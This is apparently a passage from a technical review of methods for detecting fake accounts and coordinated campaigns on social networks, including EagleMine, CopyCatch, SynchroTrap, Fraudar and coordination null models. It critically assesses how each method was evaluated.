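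Islands from different branches of the tree are sometimes fragments of one group. EagleMine stitches nearby islands together if the combined island passes the same test. If several pairs qualify, it first merges the pair that loses the least likelihood per point. It treats a bin as an outlier if the bin's probability is below 1 in 10,000 under every fitted distribution. The published pseudocode also drops any island that fails the test and has no children, so a small group with an odd shape may appear only among the outliers, if at all. A builder should probably keep such islands and send them to a human reviewer.

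Once the histogram exists, the running time depends on the number of occupied bins rather than the number of accounts. A 40-by-80 grid has at most 3,200 bins, however many accounts the network has. The bin widths, the step of 0.2, the 95% rule and the 1% level are all choices, although Feng and colleagues say that the method has no tuning parameters. They report that the step of 0.2 suits all their datasets.

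### Comparison with general clustering methods

EagleMine's groups matched human judgement better than those of the general methods in the comparison. X-means and G-means, which look for roughly round clusters, split the triangular majority into pieces. DBSCAN and the grid-based STING, which each use a single density threshold, found most of the dense areas after extensive manual tuning but missed some faint micro-clusters. Feng and colleagues report that the platform had deleted an unusually high share of the accounts in some of the groups these two methods missed.

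The researchers also compared the methods by description length, the number of bits needed to record the groups and then correct the errors in the predicted bin counts. EagleMine's descriptions were on average 81.6% shorter than STING's, 79.0% shorter than DBSCAN's, 65.5% shorter than X-means' and 20.2% shorter than G-means'. A short description means that the curves fit the histogram well, but it doesn't show whether the accounts are fraudulent. A simplified EagleMine with ordinary normal curves, neither truncated nor mixed, was less than 5% worse, so it is a sensible version to build first.

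The comparison leaves out HDBSCAN, perhaps the most relevant method because it also builds a hierarchy of clusters at different densities. Feng and colleagues excluded it because its running time grows with the square of the number of accounts and because the available software could not handle weighted data, such as bins that each stand for many accounts. With weights, the running time would depend on the number of bins instead, and 3,200 bins have only about 5 million pairs. Without HDBSCAN in the comparison, it is unclear how much of EagleMine's advantage comes from its own design and how much from using a hierarchy at all.

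EagleMine returns no micro-clusters if the chosen features show none, as happened with one histogram of Yelp reviews in the 2017 preprint. An empty result therefore doesn't mean that a network is free of fraud.

### The suspiciousness score

EagleMine ranks the groups by how far they depart from the main island. The score of a group is

log(mean degree) × *N* × KL(*P* ‖ *Q*),

where *N* is the number of accounts in the group, *P* is the distribution fitted to it and *Q* is the distribution fitted to the main island. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

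KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*b*) log(*P*(*b*) / *Q*(*b*)),

with the sum running over the bins *b*. It measures how badly the main island's distribution predicts the accounts in the group, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical.

For two normal distributions of a single feature there is a simple formula. If the main group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cluster has mean δ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in natural logarithms is

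KL = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + δ²)/2 − 1/2.

A cluster at distance 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of 2.303 + 4.505 − 0.5 = 6.31, which means its accounts are typically about 550 times as probable under the cluster's own distribution as under the main group's. If the cluster contains 180 accounts with a mean degree of 100, its score is 4.605 × 180 × 6.31, or about 5,200.

The score grows in proportion to *N*, so a large, slightly unusual group can outrank a small, extremely unusual one. Suppose 20,000 real users with a mean degree of 20 form a group at distance 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is only 0.5, but the score is about 30,000, nearly six times that of the 180 accounts. *N* times the divergence measures the total evidence that a group differs from the majority, and with 20,000 accounts we can be certain of even a small difference. A reviewer should also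 look at the divergence on its own, which ranks the 180 accounts above the 20,000.

The degree weight gives a score of zero to any group of accounts that each repost a single message, however large the group, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. An operator who uses each account once and then abandons it would produce such a group. Feng and colleagues added the weight in 2019 because they consider accounts with more links more suspicious, all else being equal. The 2017 score has no degree weight, so it avoids the problem.

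### The test on Sina Weibo

The main test on real data uses the Sina Weibo repost graph from November 2013, introduced earlier. EagleMine searched a histogram of users by out-degree and hubness, and another of messages by in-degree and authority. It found eight groups of users outside the main island.

In one group, 182 usernames began with "best", 178 with "black" and 223 with "18-year-old". Each account in the group had reposted about 123 messages, give or take 5, and their hubness was similar. Usernames were not among the features, so the shared prefixes are independent evidence that the accounts have a common origin. Even so, Feng and colleagues called them only possible bots in 2017. They could not collect enough data from Weibo to check, and the accounts were still active.

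Two groups to the right of the majority in the histogram formed a structure that the researchers compare to a jellyfish. One group was a dense head, whose members all reposted the same collection of messages. Members of the other reposted some of those messages and also copied and pasted advertisements for a new game, iPhone apps and Xiaomi phones. Almost half of the users in these two groups had disappeared by May 2017, three and a half years after the data collection. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Weibo's operators removing spam. The evidence for this would be stronger if the papers reported how many other users had disappeared, because ordinary people also close accounts.

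Another micro-cluster had no apparent connection to fraud. Its members reposted only messages that nobody outside the group reposted, so they formed a small network of their own. Any isolated community could produce such a cluster, and the diverse majority assumption fails in that case.

To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 5,474 users and 4,890 messages as suspicious. They looked for deleted accounts and messages, and for accounts that shared a name prefix and had similar sign-up times and numbers of friends and followers. They also labelled messages that advertised something or contained a lot of copied text. They compared EagleMine with three graph-based fraud detectors, including Fraudar, which searches for dense blocks, and SpokEn, which looks for tightly linked groups in the graph's singular vectors.

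The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random guilty account above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. EagleMine's ROC-AUC was more than 10% higher than its rivals' for users and about 50% higher for messages. The reported explanation is that Fraudar and SpokEn found users only in the densest micro-cluster, while EagleMine also found users in three others.

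These gains probably overstate EagleMine's advantage. Feng and colleagues had millions of accounts to check, so they labelled only the rivals' results and a sample from EagleMine's suspicious groups. Fraudar and SpokEn were therefore penalised for missing accounts that were in the test because EagleMine had found them. Operations that every detector missed have no labels and don't lower any detector's score, so the test cannot measure what share of the fraud on Weibo EagleMine found.

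The test also doesn't evaluate the suspiciousness score, because the researchers ranked the sampled users by hubness and the messages by authority. The score did rank the four user groups they discuss as suspicious above the other four, which is encouraging, but eight groups is a small sample.

### Injected fraud

Adding fake accounts to a real graph avoids the labelling problem, because the experimenter knows which accounts are fake. Feng and colleagues did this with beer reviews from BeerAdvocate and group memberships from the photo site Flickr. Each injected block consisted of fake users and their targets, with a random 5% to 20% of the possible links between them. In half of the trials, the fake users also linked to as many randomly chosen other items as targets, for camouflage.

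EagleMine found the blocks more accurately than Fraudar, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It did so with and without camouflage, and its results varied less from trial to trial. The other two methods, SpokEn and GetScoop, found none of the injected accounts.

The Flickr fakes were very conspicuous, however. The graph in the 2019 paper has 1.4 million users and 1.89 million memberships, or fewer than 1.4 per user. The injected blocks had 2,000 target groups, so each fake joined between 100 and 400 of them on average. The largest and densest block alone added 1.6 million links, nearly as many as the whole graph had before. (The 2021 paper lists a larger Flickr graph with about 14 memberships per user, which is still far below 100.)

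Random links also make the fakes very similar. If each fake links to each of 2,000 targets with a probability of 5%, about two-thirds of the fakes will have between 90 and 110 links. Camouflage doubles every fake's links, so the fakes remain close together in the histogram. The experiment's design therefore makes the fakes similar, and on Flickr it also makes them rare.

The BeerAdvocate test is harder because out-degree alone would not reveal the fakes, which had 25 or 50 links on average before camouflage, while real users had 47. EagleMine's success on this graph is therefore better evidence that combining out-degree with hubness works.

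### Retweet timing

A histogram can also count events instead of accounts. *ND-SYNC* (2015) deals with Twitter users whose posts attract fraudulent retweets. Its data, which Feng and colleagues reused, cover 298 users and 134,022 retweet threads, each made up of one tweet and all its retweets. The features include the number of retweets, the time until the first retweet, the time until half had arrived, and the time between the first and the last.

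Fraudulent users produced 50,435 of the threads, or 38%. In most of the micro-clusters that EagleMine found, 99% to 100% of the threads were fraudulent, and in the least pure one, 72% were. The first retweet came after about 14 seconds in some clusters and after 300 or 2,800 seconds in others, so speed alone would have been a poor test for fraud.

The number of threads makes this experiment look larger than it is. Each user contributed 450 threads on average, and a single fraudster's threads bunch together in the plots in *ND-SYNC*. A cluster of thousands of threads may therefore represent only a few users who bought retweets from the same seller. Cluster purity also doesn't measure how many fraudulent threads remained in the main island.

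EagleMine always treats the largest island as normal. This is reasonable for a whole network, but much less so for accounts already under suspicion, such as everyone who promoted a certain product last week. If most of those accounts belong to one operation, they form the largest island, and EagleMine reports the real customers as suspicious. A builder should fit the largest island on a broad sample of the network and then compare the selected accounts with it.

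### Later detectors

Later micro-cluster detectors do not use a histogram. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) uses only the distances between data points, so it works on any data with a measurable distance, including short texts. For each point, it counts the neighbours within a small radius, then doubles the radius and counts again, using 15 radii in all. For a point in a tight group of 30, the count climbs to 30, stays there while the radius crosses the empty space around the group, and jumps when the radius reaches the majority of the points. The flat stretch shows how large and how isolated the group is. McCatch ignores groups that contain more than 10% of the data.

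McCatch had the best average rank on the benchmark data when compared with 11 other detectors. It also found a cluster of 30 connections in a log of 222,027 network connections, and all 30 were confirmed attacks meant to overload a server. The comparison did not include EagleMine, and none of the data came from social network accounts, so there is no direct evidence on whether McCatch or EagleMine is better at finding fake accounts.

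McCatch takes longer on larger networks. Sánchez Vinces and colleagues estimate that its running time is proportional to *n*^(2 − 1/*u*), where *n* is the number of points and *u* describes how fully they fill the feature space. A test with a million points and *u* = 1.7 took 12 minutes. By this formula, the 41.7 million accounts in the 2009 Twitter graph would take about 39 hours on the same computer.

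The larger disagreement is about group size. All else being equal, McCatch scores smaller groups higher, while EagleMine scores larger groups higher. Lee, Shekhar and colleagues (2021) use the same rule as McCatch in *gen2Out*, which isolates anomalies with random cuts through the data. They explain that a group of 1,000 points "is not an anomaly anymore". This makes sense for their main application, detecting seizures in brain recordings, where a large group of similar readings is probably a normal state of the brain. The rule works badly for bought followers, because 1,000 was often the smallest package on sale. Anyone who uses McCatch or gen2Out to find groups of fake accounts should rank the results with a different score.

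The shape of the majority also affects which detector works. Sánchez Vinces and colleagues created 300 artificial datasets in which the ordinary points formed a round cloud, a cross or an arc. Gen2Out missed the micro-clusters in all 200 datasets with a cross or an arc, while McCatch found them in all 300 datasets. The majority in a social network's histogram is often triangular, so a detector that works only with round majorities would be risky.

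Some recent work has returned to visual inspection. *FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) looked for card fraud in a financial institution's transactions by plotting pairs of features as heatmaps, on which a person drew ellipses around the outlying cards. The features were the number of transactions, the median amount, the number of different amounts and the number of different intervals between payments. A card with 100 payments exactly five seconds apart has only one interval, so it stands out. The institution had more than 400 features, but three to five were generally enough.

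The method found three kinds of behaviour that the institution's experts had not known about, two of which they judged fraudulent or suspicious. One card was used for 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to the same small merchant and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered these payments honest and confirmed them as fraud only after Cordeiro and colleagues flagged them. This is better evidence than the Weibo labels, because the final judgement came from investigators with access to the case. But many of the marked points were single cards with repetitive activity, so the result supports the use of heatmaps more than the search for groups. The researchers plan to replace the hand-drawn ellipses with automatic detectors, possibly Gen2Out.

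## Searching for groups with shared targets or shared timing

A histogram can separate a group only if its members look alike in the plotted features. Other methods search the links between accounts and targets for groups of accounts that act on the same targets, in some cases at the same times. These methods rely on the accounts sharing a task, but the accounts don't have to look alike. For example, 200 accounts that differ in age, activity and writing style but all follow the same 20 customers still form a dense block, which is a set of accounts and a set of targets with far more links between them than expected by chance.

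No program can check every possible set of accounts, since even 100 accounts form about 10^30 different sets. Each method therefore takes a shortcut, and the shortcut largely determines which groups it misses.

### Dense blocks in singular vectors

Spectral methods start from a matrix with a row for each follower, a column for each account followed, and a 1 for each link. If the rows and columns were sorted to put a lockstep group and its targets first, their links would form a rectangle of 1s. Nobody knows the right order in advance, but the matrix's singular vectors can reveal the group without it.

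Hubness is the first left singular vector, the strongest of many. Each left vector gives every follower a score, the matching right vector gives every target a score, and the singular value measures the strength of the pair. A follower's score is the sum of its targets' scores, divided by the singular value. Two accounts that follow the same targets therefore get the same score on every left vector and land on the same point in any plot of one left vector against another.

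If the 200 accounts follow only their 20 customers, and those customers have no other followers, the block has its own pair of singular vectors, with a singular value of √(200 × 20) = 63.2. Each of the 200 accounts scores 1/√200 = 0.071 on the left vector, and every other account scores 0.

*EigenSpokes* (Prakash, Sridharan and colleagues, 2010) analysed a month of mobile phone calls among 186,000 callers. When the singular vectors of the call network were plotted against each other, many callers lay on straight lines, or "spokes", usually along the axes. The paper took the 20 highest-scoring callers on each of the first nine vectors and found that almost all of these sets contained near-cliques. An artificial network with the same degrees but no communities had no spokes, and adding 40 near-cliques of 31 to 50 members produced them. The same lines also appear in patent citations, in connections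 between internet routers and in a network of dictionary words that differ by one letter, so a spoke is evidence of tightly connected groups but not of fraud.

In *Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks* (2014), Jiang, Cui and colleagues made similar plots for Tencent Weibo. One line of points, called a "ray", came from 83,208 accounts that had 81.3% of the possible links to the same 30 users. Another plot contained small round clumps, or "pearls", from three groups of followers that shared some of their targets. Each group formed a block with about 90% of the possible links, and the overlapping blocks looked like a staircase in the sorted matrix. The whole staircase, with 10,052 followers and 270 targets, had only 43.1% of the possible links, so a method that looks for one solid rectangle could score it too low.

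To extract the groups, the program looks for spikes in the angles and distances of the plotted points and uses the accounts in those spikes as seeds. It adds every target that at least 80% of the seeds follow, then every account that follows at least 80% of those targets, and repeats until the group stops changing.

Jiang and colleagues report that the 83,208 accounts had very few links outside the block, but they measure this as a share of all possible links. The accounts followed 231 others on average, only about 24 of them within the block, so roughly nine in ten follows went elsewhere, perhaps to other customers. The direct evidence that accounts were fake is the 10,787 machine-made names described earlier, which belong to about 12% of the accounts in the ray and the staircase. A list of recommended users could also produce a block with 30 targets, much as Twitter's sign-up page produced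 a spike at 20.

Spectral methods need only the links, but they miss small groups because software normally computes only the strongest vectors of a large matrix. The block of 200 accounts has a singular value of 63.2, the same as a minor celebrity with 4,000 followers who follow nobody else. The large Weibo block has a value of about 1,280. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) showed in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* that a small enough attack always escapes a detector that uses a fixed number of top vectors.

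### CopyCatch: the same pages at the same times

Timing can make a much smaller group stand out. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook ran against fake likes on its pages, the public profiles of businesses and other organisations. The detector looks for at least *n* users who all liked the same *m* pages, with their likes on each page falling within a short time window.

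CopyCatch gives each page its own time window, so it can connect a group's likes even if the group likes one page on a Monday, another ten days later and a third the following month. A single window covering all three events would have to be very long, and would pick up many ordinary coincidences. Users can also miss some pages, as long as they match on a set share of them, such as 90%.

Finding such groups exactly is too slow on a large network, so the program searches outward from random starting points:

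1. It picks one like at random and notes the page and the time.
2. It finds other users who liked that page at about the same time, and looks for further pages that many of them also liked close together.
3. Once it has *m* pages, it keeps the users who match on enough of them and moves each page's window to the average time of their likes.
4. It chooses the pages again, favouring those that most of the current users liked within the windows, and returns to step 3.

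Beutel and colleagues prove that a slower version of the search always settles on a group, because no step can make the group worse. The version Facebook used has no such proof but settled within a few rounds in practice. In speed tests, it ran up to 5,000 searches in parallel on 3.3 billion likes, and 100 searches on 10.4 billion.

A search that starts from random likes is more likely to find large attacks than small ones. In a test on 3.3 billion likes, each run started from 1,000 of them. A group of 1,000 users who all liked the same 50 pages accounts for 50,000 likes, so only about one run in 66 would start from one of the group's likes. The search can also reach the group from other likes on the same pages, but it is still less likely to find small groups. When the researchers planted attacks in an artificial network, a single run had trouble finding groups of 50 users and 25 pages but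 caught nearly all the attackers as the groups grew.

They ran the program 20 times on the Facebook data, and after the eleventh run only about 13% of the users it caught were new. They take this as a sign that it had found most of the attacks, but it may only have found most of the large ones.

There is better evidence that the flagged groups were deceptive. Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that all of them were. With a sample this small, up to 13% of all flagged clusters could still have been innocent (at 95% confidence), though Beutel and colleagues report that false alarms were very rare.

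Only five of the 22 clusters came from fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had generated the likes in 13, and the other four involved stolen passwords, other malware or tricks that got people to like pages. The accounts in these 17 clusters probably belonged to real people, who may not have known what their accounts were doing. With this in mind, Facebook removed some of the users' likes from the previous month and blocked the users from liking pages for the following month.

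CopyCatch also limits what an operator can deliver without detection. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with example limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. By their formula, an operator with 1,000 accounts who fills 50 customers' orders one after another could deliver only 4,874 rapid likes out of a possible 50,000, and then fewer than 20 a week for each page. A cleverer schedule might allow more. The exact maximum depends on a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved when Beutel and colleagues wrote.

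The method needs the time of every like, which Facebook has but outsiders usually don't. It also needs suitable values for *n*, *m* and the window, and Facebook keeps the values it uses secret. If the values are too loose, the method can flag real enthusiasts, such as hundreds of fans who like the same five bands on the evening a music festival announces its line-up.

### SynchroTrap: comparing accounts in pairs

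CopyCatch assumes a user performs each action only once, which is true of liking a page but not of logging in or uploading photos. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, also handles repeated actions. It records each action as an account, a time and a shared item, which can be a target, such as a page or an Instagram account, or a resource, such as the IP address the action came from.

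Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same item and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The program then measures how alike two accounts are by their Jaccard similarity, the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions. If the accounts performed *a* and *b* actions in a week and *k* of them matched, the similarity is

*k* / (*a* + *b* − *k*).

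If one account has 10 follows, another has 12, and 8 match, their similarity is 8/14 = 0.57. Two ordinary users with 40 follows each and one chance match have a similarity of 1/79, or about 0.01.

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, who form about 1.8 × 10^17 pairs, so the program compares only accounts that share an item. The security team discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts because almost every account in larger clusters was malicious.

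In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. The last column of the table gives the share of accounts that Facebook's other detectors had missed, where a comparison was possible.

| Action | Shared item | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in checked sample | New to Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
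| App installations | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | – |
| Photo uploads | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | – |
| Logins | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |

Security specialists at Facebook checked random samples of the accounts, but Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes. Some samples may have been very small. For app installations, the specialists attributed 42.9% of the accounts to malware, 28.6% to fake registration, 21.4% to social engineering and 7.1% to other causes, which matches 6, 4, 3 and 1 out of 14. The 99.0% precision for page likes, however, requires a sample of about 100 or more. Nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed, but it found many accounts that other systems had overlooked.

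Linking accounts in pairs can chain unrelated accounts together. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have nothing in common, so one busy real user could connect two unrelated groups. Facebook limited the damage by cancelling an account's action only if it matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

Shared internet addresses are also likely to cause false alarms. Cao and colleagues found addresses with more than 100,000 daily users. When the staff of a large office all log in through one address at nine o'clock, their accounts look synchronised, and a minimum cluster size of 200 does not exclude them.

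Ordinary activity also lowers the similarity score. If both accounts in the first example also performed 50 unrelated actions, their similarity would fall from 0.57 to 0.07. CopyCatch avoids this problem because it ignores likes outside the group's pages.

Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that can act on one item without detection, but it is far too high to be useful. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. In their example of hourly windows over a week, the limit is more than 10^49 accounts.

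### Fraudar's density score

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector for fraudsters who add ordinary links as camouflage. The detector needs only a two-sided graph of accounts and targets, without timestamps or a similarity threshold.

Fraudar scores a set of nodes by dividing the number of links inside the set by the number of nodes, counting both accounts and targets. This is half the average degree within the set. If 200 accounts each link to the same 20 targets, the score is 4,000 links divided by 220 nodes, or 18.2. A simpler measure, the share of possible links that exist, would be useless here because one account that follows one other already scores 100%. The Fraudar score for that pair is only 0.5.

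A new node raises the score only if it brings in more links than the current average. An account that follows 19 of the 20 targets belongs in the block, while one that follows 15 would lower the score.

Celebrities and their fans form large dense areas that could easily outscore a fraud ring, so Fraudar gives less weight to links to popular accounts. Each link has a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the total number of links that the target receives. With natural logarithms, a link to a customer with 200 followers has a weight of 0.188, and a link to a celebrity with a million followers has a weight of 0.072. The weighted score of the example block is 4,000 × 0.188 / 220 = 3.4.

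Hooi and colleagues rejected the stronger weight 1/*d*, where *d* is the target's number of followers, because a target with one follower would then contribute as much as a target with a thousand, and the program would pick out isolated links. They also let each account and target have its own suspicion score, so a builder can add evidence such as a known bad internet address.

### Removing nodes one at a time

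Fraudar starts with the entire graph. At each step, it removes the node whose remaining links have the smallest total weight, then records the score of what is left. When the graph is empty, it returns the set that had the highest score.

Suppose the graph also contains 1,000 ordinary accounts and 1,000 ordinary targets. Each ordinary account follows 10 ordinary targets, and each of the 200 fake accounts follows 20 ordinary targets as camouflage. If these links are spread evenly, every ordinary target has 14 followers, 10 of which are ordinary accounts. The whole graph has 18,000 links over 2,220 nodes, so its score without the popularity weights is 8.1.

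The ordinary accounts are removed first because they have the fewest links. The ordinary targets then lose followers and are removed too, along with the fakes' camouflage links to them. The fakes always keep at least the 20 links to their customers, so they remain after every ordinary node is gone. The score reaches 18.2 when only the block is left, and removing any fake after that lowers it.

Removing a node changes the totals only for its neighbours, so the program's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links. Hooi and colleagues provide the code for download.

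This search can miss the best set, but the set it returns always has at least half the best possible score. If the best set has score *g*, every node in it has at least *g* links within the set, because removing a node with fewer would raise the score. Just before Fraudar removes the first member of the best set, that member still has at least *g* links. Every other remaining node has at least as many, because Fraudar always removes the node with the fewest. Adding up the links of all remaining nodes counts each link twice, so the number of links is at least *g*/2 times the number of nodes, and the score at that point is at least *g*/2.

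The guarantee also means that no undetected block can have more than twice the score of the set that Fraudar returns. On a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, where the average user had written about one review, Hooi and colleagues calculate that a block of 50 accounts and 100 to 1,000 products would have to be less than 2% dense to escape detection. The limit is much looser, and so less useful, on a network with very dense honest communities. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) write in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* that Fraudar is certain to return at least part of a fraudulent block that scores more than twice as high as any honest one, and that it can also catch weaker blocks.

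### Why camouflage does not thin the block

If each of the 200 fakes follows 100 ordinary accounts, the graph gains 20,000 links, but none between the fakes and their customers. The block still has 4,000 links and 220 nodes. The weights also stay the same, because they depend only on the customers' popularity, which the fakes' other follows cannot change.

This works only because the weights depend on the target. If Fraudar reduced a link's weight according to how many accounts the follower follows, each fake could lower its own score. A fake that went from following 20 accounts to following 120 would cut the weight of each of its links by a third.

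The proof applies to the block's score and doesn't guarantee detection, because another part of the graph can still score higher. The customers' real followers can also lower the score. If each of the 20 customers had 1,800 real followers as well as the 200 fakes, the weighted score would fall from 3.4 to 2.4. But customers can't easily gain real followers on demand, and people who buy followers usually want the fakes to be a noticeable share of the total.

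Hooi and colleagues tested how camouflage affects detection by adding 200 fake users and 200 fake products to a set of Amazon reviews. The fake users either had no camouflage, also reviewed random products, also reviewed popular products, or were hijacked accounts with a normal review history. In all four cases, Fraudar's F1 score was above 0.95 when the block of fake users and products was at least 4% dense. SpokEn, the detector that Prakash and colleagues built on the spokes, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%.

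Camouflage aimed at popular products even made sparse blocks easier to find. The fakes and the popular products together formed a dense area, and Fraudar returned all of them. The result included a few innocent products, but also fakes that Fraudar might otherwise have missed.

The test was easy, though. The 2,000 original users averaged 1.2 reviews each. At 4% density, each fake user reviewed eight of the fake products, and the block added two-thirds as many reviews as the original dataset contained.

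### Fraudar's test on Twitter

On the 2009 Twitter graph, Fraudar returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts. On average, each follower in the block followed 68% of those accounts, or about 2,900. Hooi and colleagues drew 125 accounts from each side of the block, mixed them with two control groups of 100, and labelled all the accounts from their profiles and tweets without knowing which group each came from. They also searched for tweets advertising TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services that sell followers.

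| Group | Advertised either service | Judged fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 41% | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 26% | 40% |
| Controls with similar follower counts | Very few | 25% |
| Random controls | Very few | 12% |

Hooi and colleagues write that a majority of the detected accounts advertised the services. This is true only of the followers (62%), and only if deleted, suspended and protected accounts are excluded. These results are still better evidence than the volunteers' labels for CatchSync, because the control groups show how many ordinary accounts would fail the same check. The advertisements are especially convincing because Fraudar did not use text to detect the accounts.

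Many of these accounts may have belonged to real people. Twitter had left the advertisers' accounts open for seven years, and accounts on both sides of the block promoted the services. This resembles the pyramid schemes that Stringhini and colleagues describe.

Fraudar did not return the 3 million newcomers who followed 20 suggested users because a block's unweighted score is always lower than its number of targets, however many accounts it has. The newcomers score just under 20, while the block that Fraudar found scores about 1,400. This limit avoids a huge false alarm here, but it also hides real fraud, since the Weibo block of 83,208 accounts and 30 targets would score only 24.

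A single run of Fraudar can miss suspicious groups. On Sina Weibo, for example, it found users in only the densest of several. One remedy is to delete the links in the first block and run the program again, several times if necessary. Fraudar also returns a block even when a network contains no fraud, so its output always needs checking.

Spreading the links over more accounts lowers the score far more than camouflage does. The same 4,000 links from 2,000 accounts would score only 2.0. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a basic weakness of methods that search for dense blocks.

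### Networks of similar accounts

Researchers who study political influence operations mostly work with public posts, because they rarely have login records or a complete follow graph. The operations they study aim to spread messages rather than serve customers. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds networks by linking accounts that left similar traces. These traces can be account identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing patterns. The paper's case studies include campaigns around US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation.

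The procedure starts with a two-sided graph that connects accounts to traces, such as the hashtags or web addresses they posted. The program then links accounts directly according to how many traces they share, and tightly connected groups in the new network are candidates for closer review. One way to measure the overlap is Jaccard similarity, which SynchroTrap uses. Rare traces should count for more, for the same reason that Fraudar reduces the weight of popular targets. Two accounts that link to the same ten obscure blogs probably have more in common than two that link to a national newspaper.

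The choice of trace determines which coincidences count as suspicious. If two people each post the same five hashtags in random order, the orders will match only once in 120 times, so a matching sequence is much stronger evidence of coordination than a matching set. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes how Pacheco and colleagues used timing to study propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria. They linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its publication, which is hardly enough time to read it and decide to share it.

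The 2021 paper also describes a toolkit by Graham and colleagues that links accounts in five ways, if they

- retweet the same tweet,
- post identical text,
- post similar text,
- share the same web address, or
- reply to the same tweet.

These networks need far less data than CopyCatch or SynchroTrap, but an analyst has to choose a threshold for each kind of trace. Chance overlaps join thousands of unrelated accounts into one large group if the threshold is too low, and only accounts with nearly identical traces remain if it is too high. The results also depend on the trace, because an operation that reuses images but varies its hashtags appears in the image network but not in the hashtag network.

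Real supporters leave shared traces too. Members of a campaign group who copy a suggested post publish the same text, links and hashtags in the same order, and may all do so within minutes of receiving the email that asked them to.

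## Checking whether a flagged cluster is a coordinated operation

A detector that searches for dense groups will nearly always return one. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, searched for such groups in data from 26 known influence operations, using seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or replying to a post. The searches found significantly dense groups for nearly every kind of action, even where they missed the operation. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who is in the group or why they act alike.

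Very active accounts look alike by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimated how similar two unconnected accounts would be in their use of hashtags, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce such a match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

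Timing has the same problem, and the result depends on how the analyst defines chance. Iannucci and colleagues compared four models of independent behaviour. One preserves each account's daily rhythm, so two people who both post at lunchtime do not look coordinated. Another preserves each post's popularity curve, so people who react to a viral post in its first hour do not look coordinated either. The choice of model changed how detectable most kinds of action appeared. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) tested earlier reports that different states' operations had coordinated with each other. According to Iannucci and colleagues, the statistical evidence disappeared once the analysis included ordinary accounts for comparison.

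Small groups need much stronger evidence than large ones. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a *p*-value, the probability that independent accounts would act so closely together. The signal μ is the average of −ln *p* within the group, minus 1, which is its average under chance. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, an exhaustive search succeeds if

μ > 2√(ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

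In a network of a million accounts, μ must exceed 0.17 for a group of 1,000 and 1.5 for a group of 20. Under the model, about 8% of pairs in the large group and 30% in the small one must then have a *p*-value below 0.05, compared with 5% by chance. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large networks, and no computer could carry out the exhaustive search. A fast test that adds up all the scores needs a μ of 1.4 even for the group of 1,000.

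### Ordinary groups that act alike

The diverse majority assumption fails whenever real people organise. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) studied the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most in the month before the vote. It measured how much each pair's retweets overlapped, giving more weight to less popular posts. Three small groups were the most coordinated, ahead of the main parties' supporters. Two consisted of activists, one campaigning for women affected by a higher pension age and the other against a tax measure called the loan charge. The third attacked the Labour party, mainly over antisemitism.

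Politicians' accounts can also look like a coordinated operation. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) describes a classifier trained to separate ten state-backed operations from legitimate communities, including members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. The classifier misclassified Congress as an operation around the time of the 2019 State of the Union address, and Parliament around Remembrance Sunday.

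Software can make real users act alike. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical hashtag sequences on one day in October 2018, the largest group had 404 members, all of whom had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president about gun deaths. Share buttons on news sites also produce identical messages. A broadcaster's regional accounts may post the same headline within the same minute, and a retail chain's branches may all post the same offer on the same morning.

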